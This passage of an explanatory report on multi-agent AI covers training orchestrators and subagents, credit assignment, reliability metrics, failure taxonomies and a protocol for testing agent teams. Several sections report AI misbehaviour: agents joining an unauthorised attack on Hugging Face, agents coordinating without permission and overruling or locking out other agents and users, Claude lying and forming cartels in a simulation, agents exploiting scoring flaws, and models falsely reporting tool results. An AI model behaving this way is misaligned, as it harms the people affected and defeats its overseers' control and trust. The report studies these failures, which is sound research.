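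The commentary calls this a successful truce but a failed delegation. In the agents' defence, at most one of the three users could have got the language they wanted. The contest stopped the sabotage and produced a comparison that the users might find useful, but none of them had asked for the fastest program. The user who wanted Go might have had a team that knew only Go, which a speed test would not reveal. Anthropic's outcome measure counts both the contest and the request for human help as truces, so the 98% includes episodes in which agents overruled their users as well as those in which they consulted them.

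The commentary proposes that agents should not be able to negotiate who can change a goal, who can stop the work and who judges the result. It dismisses leads that exist only as a role in a prompt, citing the swarms whose appointed chief executive made little difference to the game they built. The budget experiment is some evidence against dismissing such leads, because leads who could only advise still improved every team. However, those leads had a clear objective, and every user had told their agent to follow the lead's decisions.

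Whether a concession is reasonable or abandons an instruction also depends on the user's permission. Omar told his agent to drop as many routine checks as necessary, so it can stop them without letting him down. Rosa's agent likewise has permission to wait until Friday. The Go agent had no such permission, but it could have run the contest, stopped work, sent its user the results and asked whether to give way. Anyone who delegates work on something shared can make this easier by stating in the request what the agent may give up and which decisions it must bring back.

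## Training models to delegate and to work as subagents

A model trained to finish tasks by itself has had little practice in splitting up work, waiting for other agents or using their partial results. A prompt can describe these skills, but the model may still do the work itself, like the lead agents in Claude Code that did their teammates' tasks instead of waiting. In 2025, the prompt for Anthropic's research system had to specify how many subagents to start for each kind of question. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that companies would replace such rules with training, just as training had made it unnecessary to tell models to think step by step.

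The main method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.

### Who gets the credit

A common version of reinforcement learning compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem:

A = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

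Here *r* is an attempt's score, and *A* is its advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages what the model wrote in that attempt. If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two successes get an advantage of +1 and the two failures get −1.

With a team, a single score has to cover several agents. Suppose the case agent in the refund example misreads the shop's policy, but the payments agent notices and the customer gets the right amount. The attempt scores 1, so every agent gets +1, including the case agent. If an attempt fails, even an agent that did its job perfectly gets −1. Credit assignment is the problem of working out what score each agent deserves.

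These mistakes partly cancel out over many attempts. If the case agent misreads the policy in 10 of 50 successful attempts and 30 of 50 failed ones, the error is followed by +1 ten times and −1 thirty times, so training still discourages it. But learning this way takes more attempts, and it gets harder as the team grows because each agent has less influence on the result.

### The Conductor

The simplest way around the problem is to train only one agent. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained a small orchestrator with 7 billion parameters to direct much larger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The Conductor writes its whole plan before any work begins. For a small programming problem, the plan might look like this:

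```python
model_id = [2, 0]
subtasks = ["Find a fast way to count the pairs that add up to 10.",
            "Turn the previous agent's method into a Python function."]
access_list = [[], ["all"]]
```

Each training attempt has four steps:

1. The Conductor reads a question and writes a plan with up to five subtasks, choosing a worker for each.
2. The software sends each worker its instruction, together with any earlier answers that the access list allows. Here, worker 2 starts with nothing, and worker 0 receives worker 2's answer.
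3. The last worker's output becomes the team's answer.
4. The plan scores 0 if the software can't read it, 0.5 if it is readable but the answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is correct.

Training used 960 problems and ran for 200 rounds, each with 64 plans for each of four questions, for a total of 51,200 plans. Training did not change the workers, so a developer can train an orchestrator for models available only through a paid service. The finished Conductor cost $0.024 per question to run. At that rate, the plans would cost roughly $1,200, plus the use of two graphics processors for training.

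Early in training, the Conductor wrote sensible subtasks but did not assign a worker to check the results. Later it added planning and verification, and used more steps for hard coding problems than for multiple-choice questions. On one coding benchmark, it learned to have Gemini and Claude plan and GPT-5 write the final program. A version with 3 billion parameters learned to pick the same workers but scored lower, which Nielsen and colleagues attribute to worse instructions. This suggests that choosing the right model for a task is easier to learn than writing good instructions for it.

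The main comparison covered four benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and coding. Every worker was limited to 4,096 tokens per answer and minimal reasoning, except where the table lists different settings.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| RouterDC, which picks one model per question | 52.4 |
| MASRouter, which picks models and a ready-made team structure | 56.9 |
| Mixture-of-Agents, which combines answers from several models | 62.1 |
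| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, the best single worker | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 revising its own answer up to five times | 64.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, with five times the token limit | 67.6 |
| Conductor | 72.4 |

The Conductor cost about half as much per question as Mixture-of-Agents, but MASRouter cost even less. The Conductor also had an advantage in this test because it had trained under the same limits the test imposed.

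When the workers could reason at full length, the Conductor averaged 77.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 74.8 for GPT-5 alone. On the four benchmarks in the table, its lead over the best single worker shrank from 8.2 points to 1.1. Much of what the Conductor added was evidently planning and checking that a strong model can do by itself when it can reason at length. The experiment tested delegation without shared state, since the workers exchanged only text and could not damage one another's files or bookings.

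### MSARL: a reasoner and a tool agent

In *Reducing Cognitive Overhead in Tool Use via Multi-Small-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two agents together and tried to give each its own training signal. They had noticed that some small models reasoned worse about mathematics when they could also run code. In one case, when the code returned an error, the model invented a false rule about matrix powers.

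The MSARL method separates reasoning from reading tool results. The reasoning agent works on the problem and writes a program, which the software runs. The tool agent receives the program and its output, then writes one sentence on what the program does and another on what the output means. The reasoning agent reads these sentences and finishes the solution. Both agents are very small, with about 1.5 billion parameters each.

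For each training problem, the reasoning agent makes three attempts. The tool agent writes three interpretations of each attempt's output, and the reasoning agent completes a separate solution from each interpretation. A correct answer in the required format scores 1, and anything else scores 0.

Suppose three interpretations of the same output lead to scores of 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so the interpretations get advantages of +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. Because everything before the interpretation was identical, any consistent difference in scores must come from the interpretation, which solves the tool agent's credit problem.

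The reasoning agent's training signal is flawed, at least in the published equations. The grade for each of its attempts is the average of the tool agent's three advantages. Those advantages are measured from the mean of the three scores, so they always average zero, and every attempt by the reasoning agent gets the same grade. Comparing the reasoning agent's attempts by the tool agent's raw scores would fix this. An attempt with scores of 1, 1 and 1 would then rank above one with scores of 1, 0 and 0.

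The individual benchmark scores that Wang and colleagues report also don't support their averages. The reported averages are 55.9% for the trained pair, 52.6% for the same pair before training, and 50.0% for a single agent that can run code.

| Benchmark | One agent with code | Pair before training | Pair after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 16.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
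| MATH-500 | 75.6 | 74.4 | 77.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 48.5 | 47.0 | 49.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 57.5 |
| Average of the five scores | 46.0 | 45.4 | 43.5 |

The trained pair beats the single agent on only two benchmarks, by no more than 2 points, so no weighted average of these scores could give it a lead of 5.9. The pair looks somewhat better when each system takes a majority vote over eight answers, winning on four of the five benchmarks. MSARL is more useful as an illustration of how to assign credit than as evidence that training a pair of agents works.

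### Moonshot's trained swarm

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has published the most detailed account of this kind of training at large scale. Its February 2026 technical report, *Kimi K2.5*, describes an orchestrator that creates its own subagents and runs them in parallel. As with the Conductor, only the orchestrator learns. The subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their answers like any other tool result. Moonshot keeps the subagents fixed because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which subagents did well, a problem known as credit assignment.

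Training an orchestrator brings a difficulty of its own, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. The orchestrator settles into doing everything itself and never finds out whether delegation would have helped. The reward therefore has three parts:

*r* = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf

The first part, r_parallel, rewards starting subagents. Alone, it would encourage the orchestrator to start many needlessly, so r_finish rewards the proportion of subtasks that the subagents complete. The last part, r_perf, scores the final result. The orchestrator could still collect the first two rewards by assigning trivial subtasks, so Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, leaving only r_perf by the end of training.

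Moonshot also limits "critical steps", which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, and they take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the total is 31 critical steps. Dividing the same work more evenly, into 17, 17 and 18 steps, reduces the total to 19. The limit trains the orchestrator to save time but not money, because the subagents take 52 steps between them either way.

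| Benchmark | One agent | Trained swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard web research) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own tests for swarms | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. On BrowseComp, a single agent scored 74.9 when its software managed its context, so most of the swarm's 17.8-point improvement was available without a team. Moonshot compared the swarm with a single agent and not with an untrained orchestrator, so the results don't separate the benefit of training from the benefit of having subagents. Accuracy did rise during training as the orchestrator ran more work in parallel, which suggests that training helped.

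*Agent Swarm*, Kimi's web page for the product, says the current version can direct up to 300 subagents through 4,000 steps and names the same training method. Moonshot released the newer model, Kimi K3, without disclosing its training methods but promised to publish a technical report later, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

The leading American laboratories publish less. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson found public evidence that they train models to work as subagents, but none of more complex team training. Their system cards, the reports that accompany new models, contain hardly any tests of several agents together. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 has some basic ones, and the only other test Anderson found is Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing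 vending-machine businesses.

### Shared rewards and individual rewards

Frozen subagents can't learn to work better with other agents. In *s3*, a study from November, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained every member of a team at once. Each team had four copies of a small model, with one tool for sending messages and another for reading them. The agents had no assigned roles and worked at the same time.

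In one task, each agent received a private number, and the team succeeded if any agent returned all four in order. Every agent received the same reward:

R = S·(1 − 0.25·tokens used / tokens allowed)

S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so a team that succeeds with half its tokens earns 0.875. Eight teams attempted each problem, and every agent received its team's advantage. This crude method gives good and bad contributions the same credit, but it worked well.

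| Training method | Success with four agents |
|---|---|
| Shared reward | 93% |
| Imitating the team's own successful attempts | 35% |
| Reward only for an agent's own correct answer | 13% |

With individual rewards, sending a number helped only the other agents. The agents learned to read their messages before they learned to share anything, and many eventually stopped sending messages. With the shared reward, about 80% of teams settled on a simple routine in which each agent announces its number once. The routine still worked better than the alternatives in teams of up to twelve, but all the methods performed poorly with sixteen.

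In the second task, however, individual rewards worked about as well as shared ones. Agents searched separate copies of the same maze, and the team succeeded as soon as one of them found the exit. Jha and colleagues attribute the similar results to teammates' reports, which help each agent find the exit in its own copy. Different starting points may also help explain why the results differed between the two tasks. The maze agents had first trained on demonstrations that included messages, while the agents with private numbers had only a prompt that explained the task and gave sample message calls.

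These models had only 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and each result comes from one training run. A gap of 80 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but larger models may not stop sharing information as quickly. The finding is still a reason to avoid rewarding each agent only for its own success when the others need information it has.

A developer could instead reward each agent for its contribution to the team's result, if that contribution can be measured reliably. If a grader reads the trace and judges who helped, a subagent can raise its score by writing "I found the cause" in its report. Anderson warns that such rewards invite agents to exaggerate their contributions, to rely on others' work, or to obscure what they did so that nobody else can take the credit. Adding a second grader to catch this behavior may only train the agents to do it more subtly.

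MSARL's approach is harder to cheat because it measures what happens when one agent's contribution changes, not what the agent reports about itself. But it takes more computation. Testing three versions of each contribution in a team of ten would require finishing the task 30 times for every attempt.

### Does subagent training make agents too deferential?

Training rewards a subagent for doing what another model asks. This could teach it to follow a legitimate orchestrator, or to go along with any agent that sends it a message. The difference matters because messages from the orchestrator and from other agents all reach the model as text.

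In July 2026, OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation found one another and joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anderson reports OpenAI's view that subagent training was important in making its agents defer to other agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", and that some risked failing their own tasks to do so. Their investigation did not examine whether subagent training contributed to this behaviour.

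Other causes are also plausible. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and expected to benefit from whatever the group discovered, which would give even an uncooperative agent a reason to join. OpenAI's technical report on the incident also discusses the models' persistence and their tendency to exploit flaws in scoring. Separating these explanations would require comparing two versions of a model that differ only in whether they had subagent training, and Anderson cites no such comparison.

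It is also unclear how far the effect extends beyond OpenAI. Anthropic's agents coordinated without permission in a separate incident, which Anderson considers less serious. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training, but this is unconfirmed. If models without that training behave the same way, they may have learned from other tasks that recruiting and helping fellow agents is useful. Anderson would find that more worrying, and changing the subagent training would not fix it.

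Agents don't always defer. In Anthropic's experiment with three programming languages, they locked one another out of a shared machine. But those agents had incompatible tasks, whereas the OpenAI agents largely shared a goal. An agent might readily help others that share its goal and still act against those that obstruct it.

The evidence for the opposite side effect is better. Anthropic had trained Claude to run businesses and resist hostile agents, and in Vending Bench Arena Claude lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds. When Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Leaving out subagent training in the same way would show much more about deference than transcripts of one incident can.

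If the test confirmed OpenAI's view, developers could add training tasks where a message comes from an agent with no authority. A payments agent would earn a reward for issuing an approved refund when the front desk asks, and for declining when a stranger's agent makes the same request. Such training could go too far, since Anderson also warns that agents made resistant to manipulation may keep pursuing their current goal and become harder for people to correct.

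## Testing a team and tracing its errors

A team of agents must get many steps right in a row to finish a job, however it was designed or trained. A short calculation with invented but plausible error rates shows how quickly small risks add up and how much of the lost reliability a check can recover.

### How small error rates compound

Suppose a job takes ten steps, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and a single failed step ruins the job. If the failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more or less likely, the chance that the whole job succeeds is

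0.98¹⁰ = 81.7%

Now suppose five agents do those ten steps in sequence. The work changes hands four times, and each handoff gives the next agent everything it needs 95% of the time. The chance of success falls to

0.98¹⁰ × 0.95⁴ = 0.817 × 0.815 = 66.6%

A checker at each handoff can win back much of the loss. Say it catches 80% of the bad handoffs, never rejects a good one, and lets the sender try once more with the same 95% chance. The success rate of a handoff is then

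0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 98.8%

and that of the job is

0.98¹⁰ × 0.988⁴ = 0.817 × 0.953 = 77.9%

The checker recovers about 11 of the 15 points lost in handoffs. A single agent, which needs no handoffs, would still do slightly better, so this team is worth using only if it has some other advantage.

These calculations assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful when all the agents run on one model. Copies of a model tend to make the same choices, as the agents that picked the same branch name did, and they probably share many mistakes too. A checker running on the same model as the sender may find the same false claim plausible. If it catches only 20% of the bad handoffs, the job succeeds 69.3% of the time, barely better than with no checker. Voting has the same weakness. If three agents each err 10% of the time, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases when their errors are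 independent, but in 10% when they always err together.

Agents can also pass errors to one another. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases from a forecasting experiment. In one, the later agents in a pipeline committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In the other, agents criticized one another's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared.

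### Succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether the same request works every time, which matters a good deal to a shop that issues refunds. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed a measure for this called pass^k. It is the chance that *k* separate attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If a developer runs one task *n* times and *c* of the runs succeed, the estimate for that task is

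pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. Suppose six of eight runs succeed. The average is 75%, but for four in a row the estimate is C(6, 4) / C(8, 4) = 15/70, or 21%. Of the 70 ways to pick four of those eight runs, only 15 avoid both failures. (Raising 0.75 to the fourth power gives 32%. With so few runs that shortcut is too high on average, because a lucky sample raises the fourth power by more than an unlucky one lowers it.)

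A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For the same eight runs, pass@4 is 100%, since any four of them include a success. Brooker (2026) calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving" and argues that users of agents are far less tolerant. Brooker accepts it where tasks are simple, no person is waiting, and a reliable evaluator can pick out the good attempt. WybeCoder's proof checker is such an evaluator, but a customer who receives four refunds can't be relied on to pick out the one that is correct.

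τ-bench itself tests one agent in simulated customer service. A language model plays the customer, the agent uses the tools of a shop or an airline, and a script compares the final database with the correct one. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single try but fewer than 25% eight times in a row. Those scores are history now. They do show the independence assumption failing in the other direction, though. If every task had had the same 61% chance, eight straight successes would have occurred only 2% of the time. GPT-4o must have solved some tasks nearly always and others hardly ever.

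Researchers still use pass^k, usually with a smaller *k*. *CAST* (2026), a method for training tool-calling agents, reports it on τ-bench and on τ-trait, an extension with more varied simulated customers. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts these tests to Southeast Asian languages, runs each task three times and divides pass^3 by the average success rate. An agent that averages 60% and has a pass^3 of 45% scores 0.75. The ratio should be reported with the average, because an agent that solves the same tenth of the tasks in every run and fails the rest gets a perfect score of 1.

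Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a different formula for the same property:

consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here *p* is the success rate on one task. A task that always works or always fails scores 1, one that works half the time scores 0, and one that works 75% of the time scores 0.25. This is one of twelve metrics used by Rabanser and colleagues. Others measure whether repeated runs take similar actions and cost similar amounts, and how well an agent handles tool timeouts. Across 15 models released over two years, they found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability. Their paper dates from February 2026, before the current models.

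### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

Developers can't tell from these scores what to fix. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read 150 traces from teams of agents and sorted the problems into 14 failure modes in three groups. They then applied the scheme to more than 1,600 traces from seven systems. The shares in the table are out of all the failures they labelled.

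| Group | Share | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task; disobeying the role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
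| Verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking wrongly |

The first group includes disobeying the task. One team was asked for a chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4", but wrote one that accepts pairs of board coordinates. The second group includes withholding information. In one case, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had learned from the documentation that the username should be a phone number, but it didn't tell the supervisor, and the login failed. For the third group, Cemri and colleagues describe a reviewer that confirmed that a chess program compiled but never ran it or tested it against the rules of chess.

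To test whether other people could apply the categories, three annotators labelled 15 traces separately. Cemri and colleagues report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters most for rare failures. If two annotators each mark a failure in 10% of traces, they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), mostly that the failure is absent. Observed agreement of 90% therefore gives a κ of only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

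Agreement among the three annotators was high, at 0.88, but 15 traces are too few to show much about the rarest modes. Withheld information made up less than 1% of the labelled failures, so the sample may have contained no cases of it. A language model, OpenAI's o1, did the labelling at scale, and its agreement with the human labels was somewhat lower, at 0.77.

Most of the traces came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2024 and early 2025. The percentages describe those models in those seven systems, and there is no reason to expect them to hold for a team built today. The categories will probably last longer. Clearer role descriptions and an added check against the overall goal both raised the success rate of ChatDev, a simulated software company, although many failures remained.

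*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the categories to newer models, and to successful traces as well as failed ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, wrong checking appeared in 66% of the failures and 14% of the successes. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. A failure mode that appears in half of the successes can't explain a failure by itself, so a developer who labels only failed traces may fix something harmless.

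The taxonomy also fits some teams better than others. Cemri and colleagues studied agents that share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that keep their state private, like the shop's agent and the courier's in the A2A example. These agents have no shared conversation to lose or restart, so those failure modes don't apply. But an agent may never discover that another has the ability it needs, and none of the 14 modes covers that failure.

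### Twelve tool errors and three agents

Tool calls are the easiest part of an agent's work to check automatically. Earlier lists of tool errors dealt with single agents. ToolScan, which *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarizes, lists seven types of error, including wrong argument values, repeated calls and invented function names. In *When Agents Fail to Act* (January 2026), Huang, Malwe and Wang set out to extend this approach to teams.

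Their team reconciles invoices. An email agent takes in each document and uses a tool that extracts text from images, a data agent queries and updates a database, and a reconciliation agent coordinates the work and makes the final decision. Huang and colleagues distinguish four types of error:

- The agent never makes a valid call.
- It makes the call with wrong arguments.
- The tool returns an error.
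- The tool runs, but its output makes a later stage fail.

Combining these with the three tools (text extraction, database query and database update) gives twelve categories. Each model took 1,980 synthetic tests. GPT-4.1 and the open model Qwen2.5-32B passed them all, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 passed 96.6%, and the 3-billion version passed 13.9%. The small models mostly failed to call a tool at all. Huang and colleagues read 200 such failures and found that about 68% were plain omissions. A model would state an invoice amount as if it had queried the database, without having called the tool.

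The experiment reveals little about how the agents work together, because each of the twelve error categories names a tool and none covers a message between agents. The published counts also suggest that each failed test received exactly one label. GPT-4.1 nano has 284 labelled errors, and 284 out of 1,980 tests matches its failure rate of 14.3%. If the email agent reads an invoice correctly but passes on the wrong invoice number, the data agent will make a well-formed query for the wrong invoice. The failure will then be recorded as a database error with wrong arguments, which is where it surfaced, although the mistake began with the email agent's message.

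The developer could separate the agents' own errors from handoff errors by testing each agent alone, with correct input, and then testing the full chain. If each of the three agents succeeds 98% of the time alone and their errors are independent, the chain should succeed 94.1% of the time. If it succeeds only 85% of the time, the handoffs probably cause the additional failures.

Huang and colleagues set the models' temperature to zero, which is meant to make a model give the same answer each time. Qwen2.5-7B's pass rate still ranged from 49.3% to 58.5% across three computers, so repeated runs are needed even at zero temperature.

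### AgentWorld: jobs that need several agents

Most benchmarks for testing teams began as tests for one agent. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7*, counts seven of these among nine common benchmarks and points out that they can't show how much work the agents duplicated or what happened when one got stuck. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, object that comparisons of teams with single agents mostly use isolated reasoning problems, which give a team little chance to use its supposed strengths.

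*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests teams on work that is divided among the agents. Its 100 main tasks take place in an online role-playing game and involve 3 to 20 agents with different skills and equipment. In each round, every agent makes one of 13 tool calls, such as moving, crafting, handing over an item or chatting. The agents have no access to one another's contexts, so they can coordinate only by chat. A script checks whether the team has succeeded, usually from the final state of the game.

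In the first task, the team must make a magic staff from five sticks and a bead. A lumberjack has an axe, a woodworker can turn one log into four sticks, and a wizard has the bead. The team has 25 rounds to cut at least two logs, make the sticks, and get everything to someone who can craft the staff.

Shu and colleagues also measure how much of the team's effort contributed to the result. They start from the action that achieved the goal, here crafting the staff, and work backwards through the rounds. At each round, a language model judges which actions helped to make a later contributing action possible. The score is

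contributing actions / all actions

In one successful run of the staff task, 12 of 27 actions contributed, which gives 44.4%. A failed run scores zero by definition.

| Model | Tasks completed | Contributing actions, all runs | Contributing actions, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 32.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.0% | 29.4% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.0% | 20.6% | 57.1% |
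| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20.0% | 12.5% | 62.5% |

(The last figure for DeepSeek is 12.5 divided by 20.0.) Shu and colleagues conclude that less than a third of all actions contributed even for the best model. That is true by their definition, but the figure is low mainly because failed runs count as zero. The third column is roughly the second multiplied by the fourth, so it largely repeats the success rate. In successful runs, about 60% of the actions contributed, whichever model the agents used. Some of the other 40% may have been sensible at the time, such as searching a place that turned out to be empty.

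The judgments behind the score are fairly reliable. A person agreed with the judging model on 69 of 84 actions, or 82%. Chance agreement was about 50%, so κ is 0.64. The judging model was instructed to count anything even somewhat helpful, so the scores are upper limits.

These were all small or older models by the time the paper appeared in September, so the 52.0% result is weak evidence of what the strongest current models could do. The comparisons between setups may stay relevant for longer. With Gemini 3 Flash, a single agent that held every role and item completed 28.6% of the tasks, a team that couldn't chat completed 22.9%, and a team in which one agent could read every message and coordinate the rest completed 60.0%.

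Two details weaken these comparisons. A single agent gets one call per round while a team of ten gets ten, and the single agent's average of 28 rounds suggests that it had no extra rounds to compensate. The baselines also seem to come from fewer tasks, since each of the three percentages corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 35, whereas the 52.0% comes from all 100. On a 35-task subset that Shu and colleagues used for other tests, the ordinary team completed 19 tasks, or 54.3%. If the baselines used the same subset, giving one agent access to every message led to only two more completed tasks.

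AgentWorld also offers some evidence on shared errors. All four models failed on the same 27% of the tasks. If their failures had been independent, that figure would have been the product of their failure rates, 0.48 × 0.55 × 0.64 × 0.80 = 13.5%. Some tasks are harder for every model, so swapping in a model from another company won't remove all the shared failures.

Shu and colleagues found 61 faulty messages in Gemini's traces, 23 of which repeated something already known or asked about something already settled. In the staff task, one agent was still asking for sticks after the wizard had crafted the staff. Sending more messages did not obviously help. GPT-5 Mini sent 44 per task and came third, while Gemini sent 11 and came first.

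Three runs of Gemini on the 35 tasks each ended with exactly 19 successes. These totals aren't enough to calculate pass^3, the share of tasks that succeed in all three runs, which requires the results for each task. Pass^3 could be as high as 54.3%, if the same 19 tasks succeeded each time, or as low as zero, if every task failed at least once.

### Which agent caused the failure?

When a team of agents fails, someone has to find the mistake in a trace that may run to hundreds of pages. Researchers call this failure attribution. In 2026 they published many methods for automating it, but they disagree on what counts as the cause of a failure.

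The refund to a closed card is hard to blame on one agent, because the front-desk agent failed to mention that the card was closed, but the payments agent sent the money. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) defines the root cause as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. By that definition the front-desk agent is at fault, since mentioning the closed card would have prevented the mistaken refund. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead defines it as the earliest step after which failure is inevitable. Either of the other agents could still have asked about the card before the money was sent, so by this definition the payments agent is at fault.

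*ASCon* (2026) allows for several faulty agents in one run, which seems more realistic here. But all three approaches look for the source of the error among the agents, and the most useful correction was to the tool list, which had left the front-desk agent unable to read the refund policy. The developer set that list before the run began, so no step in the trace records the decision.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step from the final symptom, where the failure becomes visible. In the refund example, the symptom might be a closing message in which an agent tells the customer that the money is on its way. A developer who starts from the last error in the log will often find the symptom first.

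Two common scores for error-tracing methods are step accuracy, the share of failures for which a method names the right step, and agent accuracy, the share for which it names the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that agent accuracy is coarser, because a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. Random guessing also scores higher on agent accuracy. In a 30-step trace with three agents, a random guess finds the right step about 3% of the time and the right agent 33% of the time.

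Much of the testing of error-tracing methods uses Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs. The runs came from two agent systems that both used GPT-4o, and each is labeled with its decisive step (*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, 2026). Many methods ask a language model to read the trace, and *DCFA* (2026) reports that these methods get worse as traces get longer. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) instead calculates an error score for every step, without generating text. It identified the right step more often than the methods that rely on a language model, and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different models fail in characteristically different ways, so a method that scores well on GPT-4o's failures may not do as well on those of newer models.

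*MAESTRO* also gives two reasons to be cautious about automatic verdicts. Failed runs often finish without raising an error, so the log doesn't show where to look. Several language models also disagreed about the causes of the same failures, even though they used the same definitions.

Errors are harder still to trace when agents work simultaneously. The formal definitions in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* and the error-propagation paper assume that exactly one agent acts at each step. In the canary failure, two agents worked at once, and either would have been right if the other had finished first. Correcting either agent's timing would have fixed the outcome, so there is no good way to single out one step as the cause.

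A developer can test a suspected cause by correcting the step and running the rest again. One success proves little, though. In the group-order experiment, 45.5% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded on a second attempt with nothing changed. The useful quantity is the difference

P(success | step corrected) − P(success | step unchanged)

with both sets of runs starting from the state just before the suspect step. If nine of ten corrected runs succeed and only four of ten unchanged ones do, the step probably mattered. This requires a copy of the shared state that the developer can reset, and tools that don't send real emails or real money.

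### A protocol for testing a team

Suppose the shop wants to know whether its three refund agents do better than one. It collects perhaps 50 requests that its staff have already handled and writes down the correct final state for each, such as $60 in store credit and no payment to the card. A script can then grade every run by comparing the final records with the correct ones, as in τ-bench. The shop should adjust its prompts on other requests, since a team will look better than it is on the cases used to tune it.

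The baseline is one agent with all eight tools and the same policy instructions. If several users shared the work, a fair baseline would be a coordinator with everyone's requests. The baseline should be designed as carefully as the team. Without a reminder to check its own work, it could lose simply because the team has a reviewer. The same doubt applies to ConAgents.

Both sides then need the same token budget, which must include every agent and every checker. *MAC-Bench* (November 2026), a benchmark of 48 business and software tasks, does this well. It compares a single agent with four team systems, gives them all the same tools and instructions, and limits every system to the same total of 5, 10 or 15 million tokens per task. If the shop is willing to pay more for a team, it can run a second comparison without the cap and report the cost beside the score.

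*MAC-Bench* runs each system only once per task with a given model, so it doesn't measure consistency. The shop should run every request several times, say eight, and reset its test database before each run. It can then report the average and pass^4 for both setups. A team with a slightly higher average but a much lower pass^4 would be a poor choice for handling money.

Because both setups face the same requests, the shop should compare them request by request. With one run each, the results might look like this:

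| | Single agent succeeds | Single agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Team succeeds | 28 | 10 |
| Team fails | 2 | 10 |

The team handles 38 of the 50 requests and the single agent 30, a difference of 16 percentage points. If the shop treats the two scores as unrelated samples, the 95% margin of error is about 18 points, and the result is inconclusive. But the two agree on 38 requests, and those reveal nothing about which is better. Of the 12 on which they differ, the team wins 10. The paired calculation uses this:

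margin of error = 1.96 × s / √n

Here *n* is the number of requests and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between the two setups, one difference per request. In this example *s* is 0.47, so the margin is about 13 points, and the team's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. With eight runs per request, each difference is between two success rates, but the formula stays the same and *n* is still 50. Treating the 400 runs on each side as independent would make the margin far too small, because eight runs of one request give the shop little information about the other 49.

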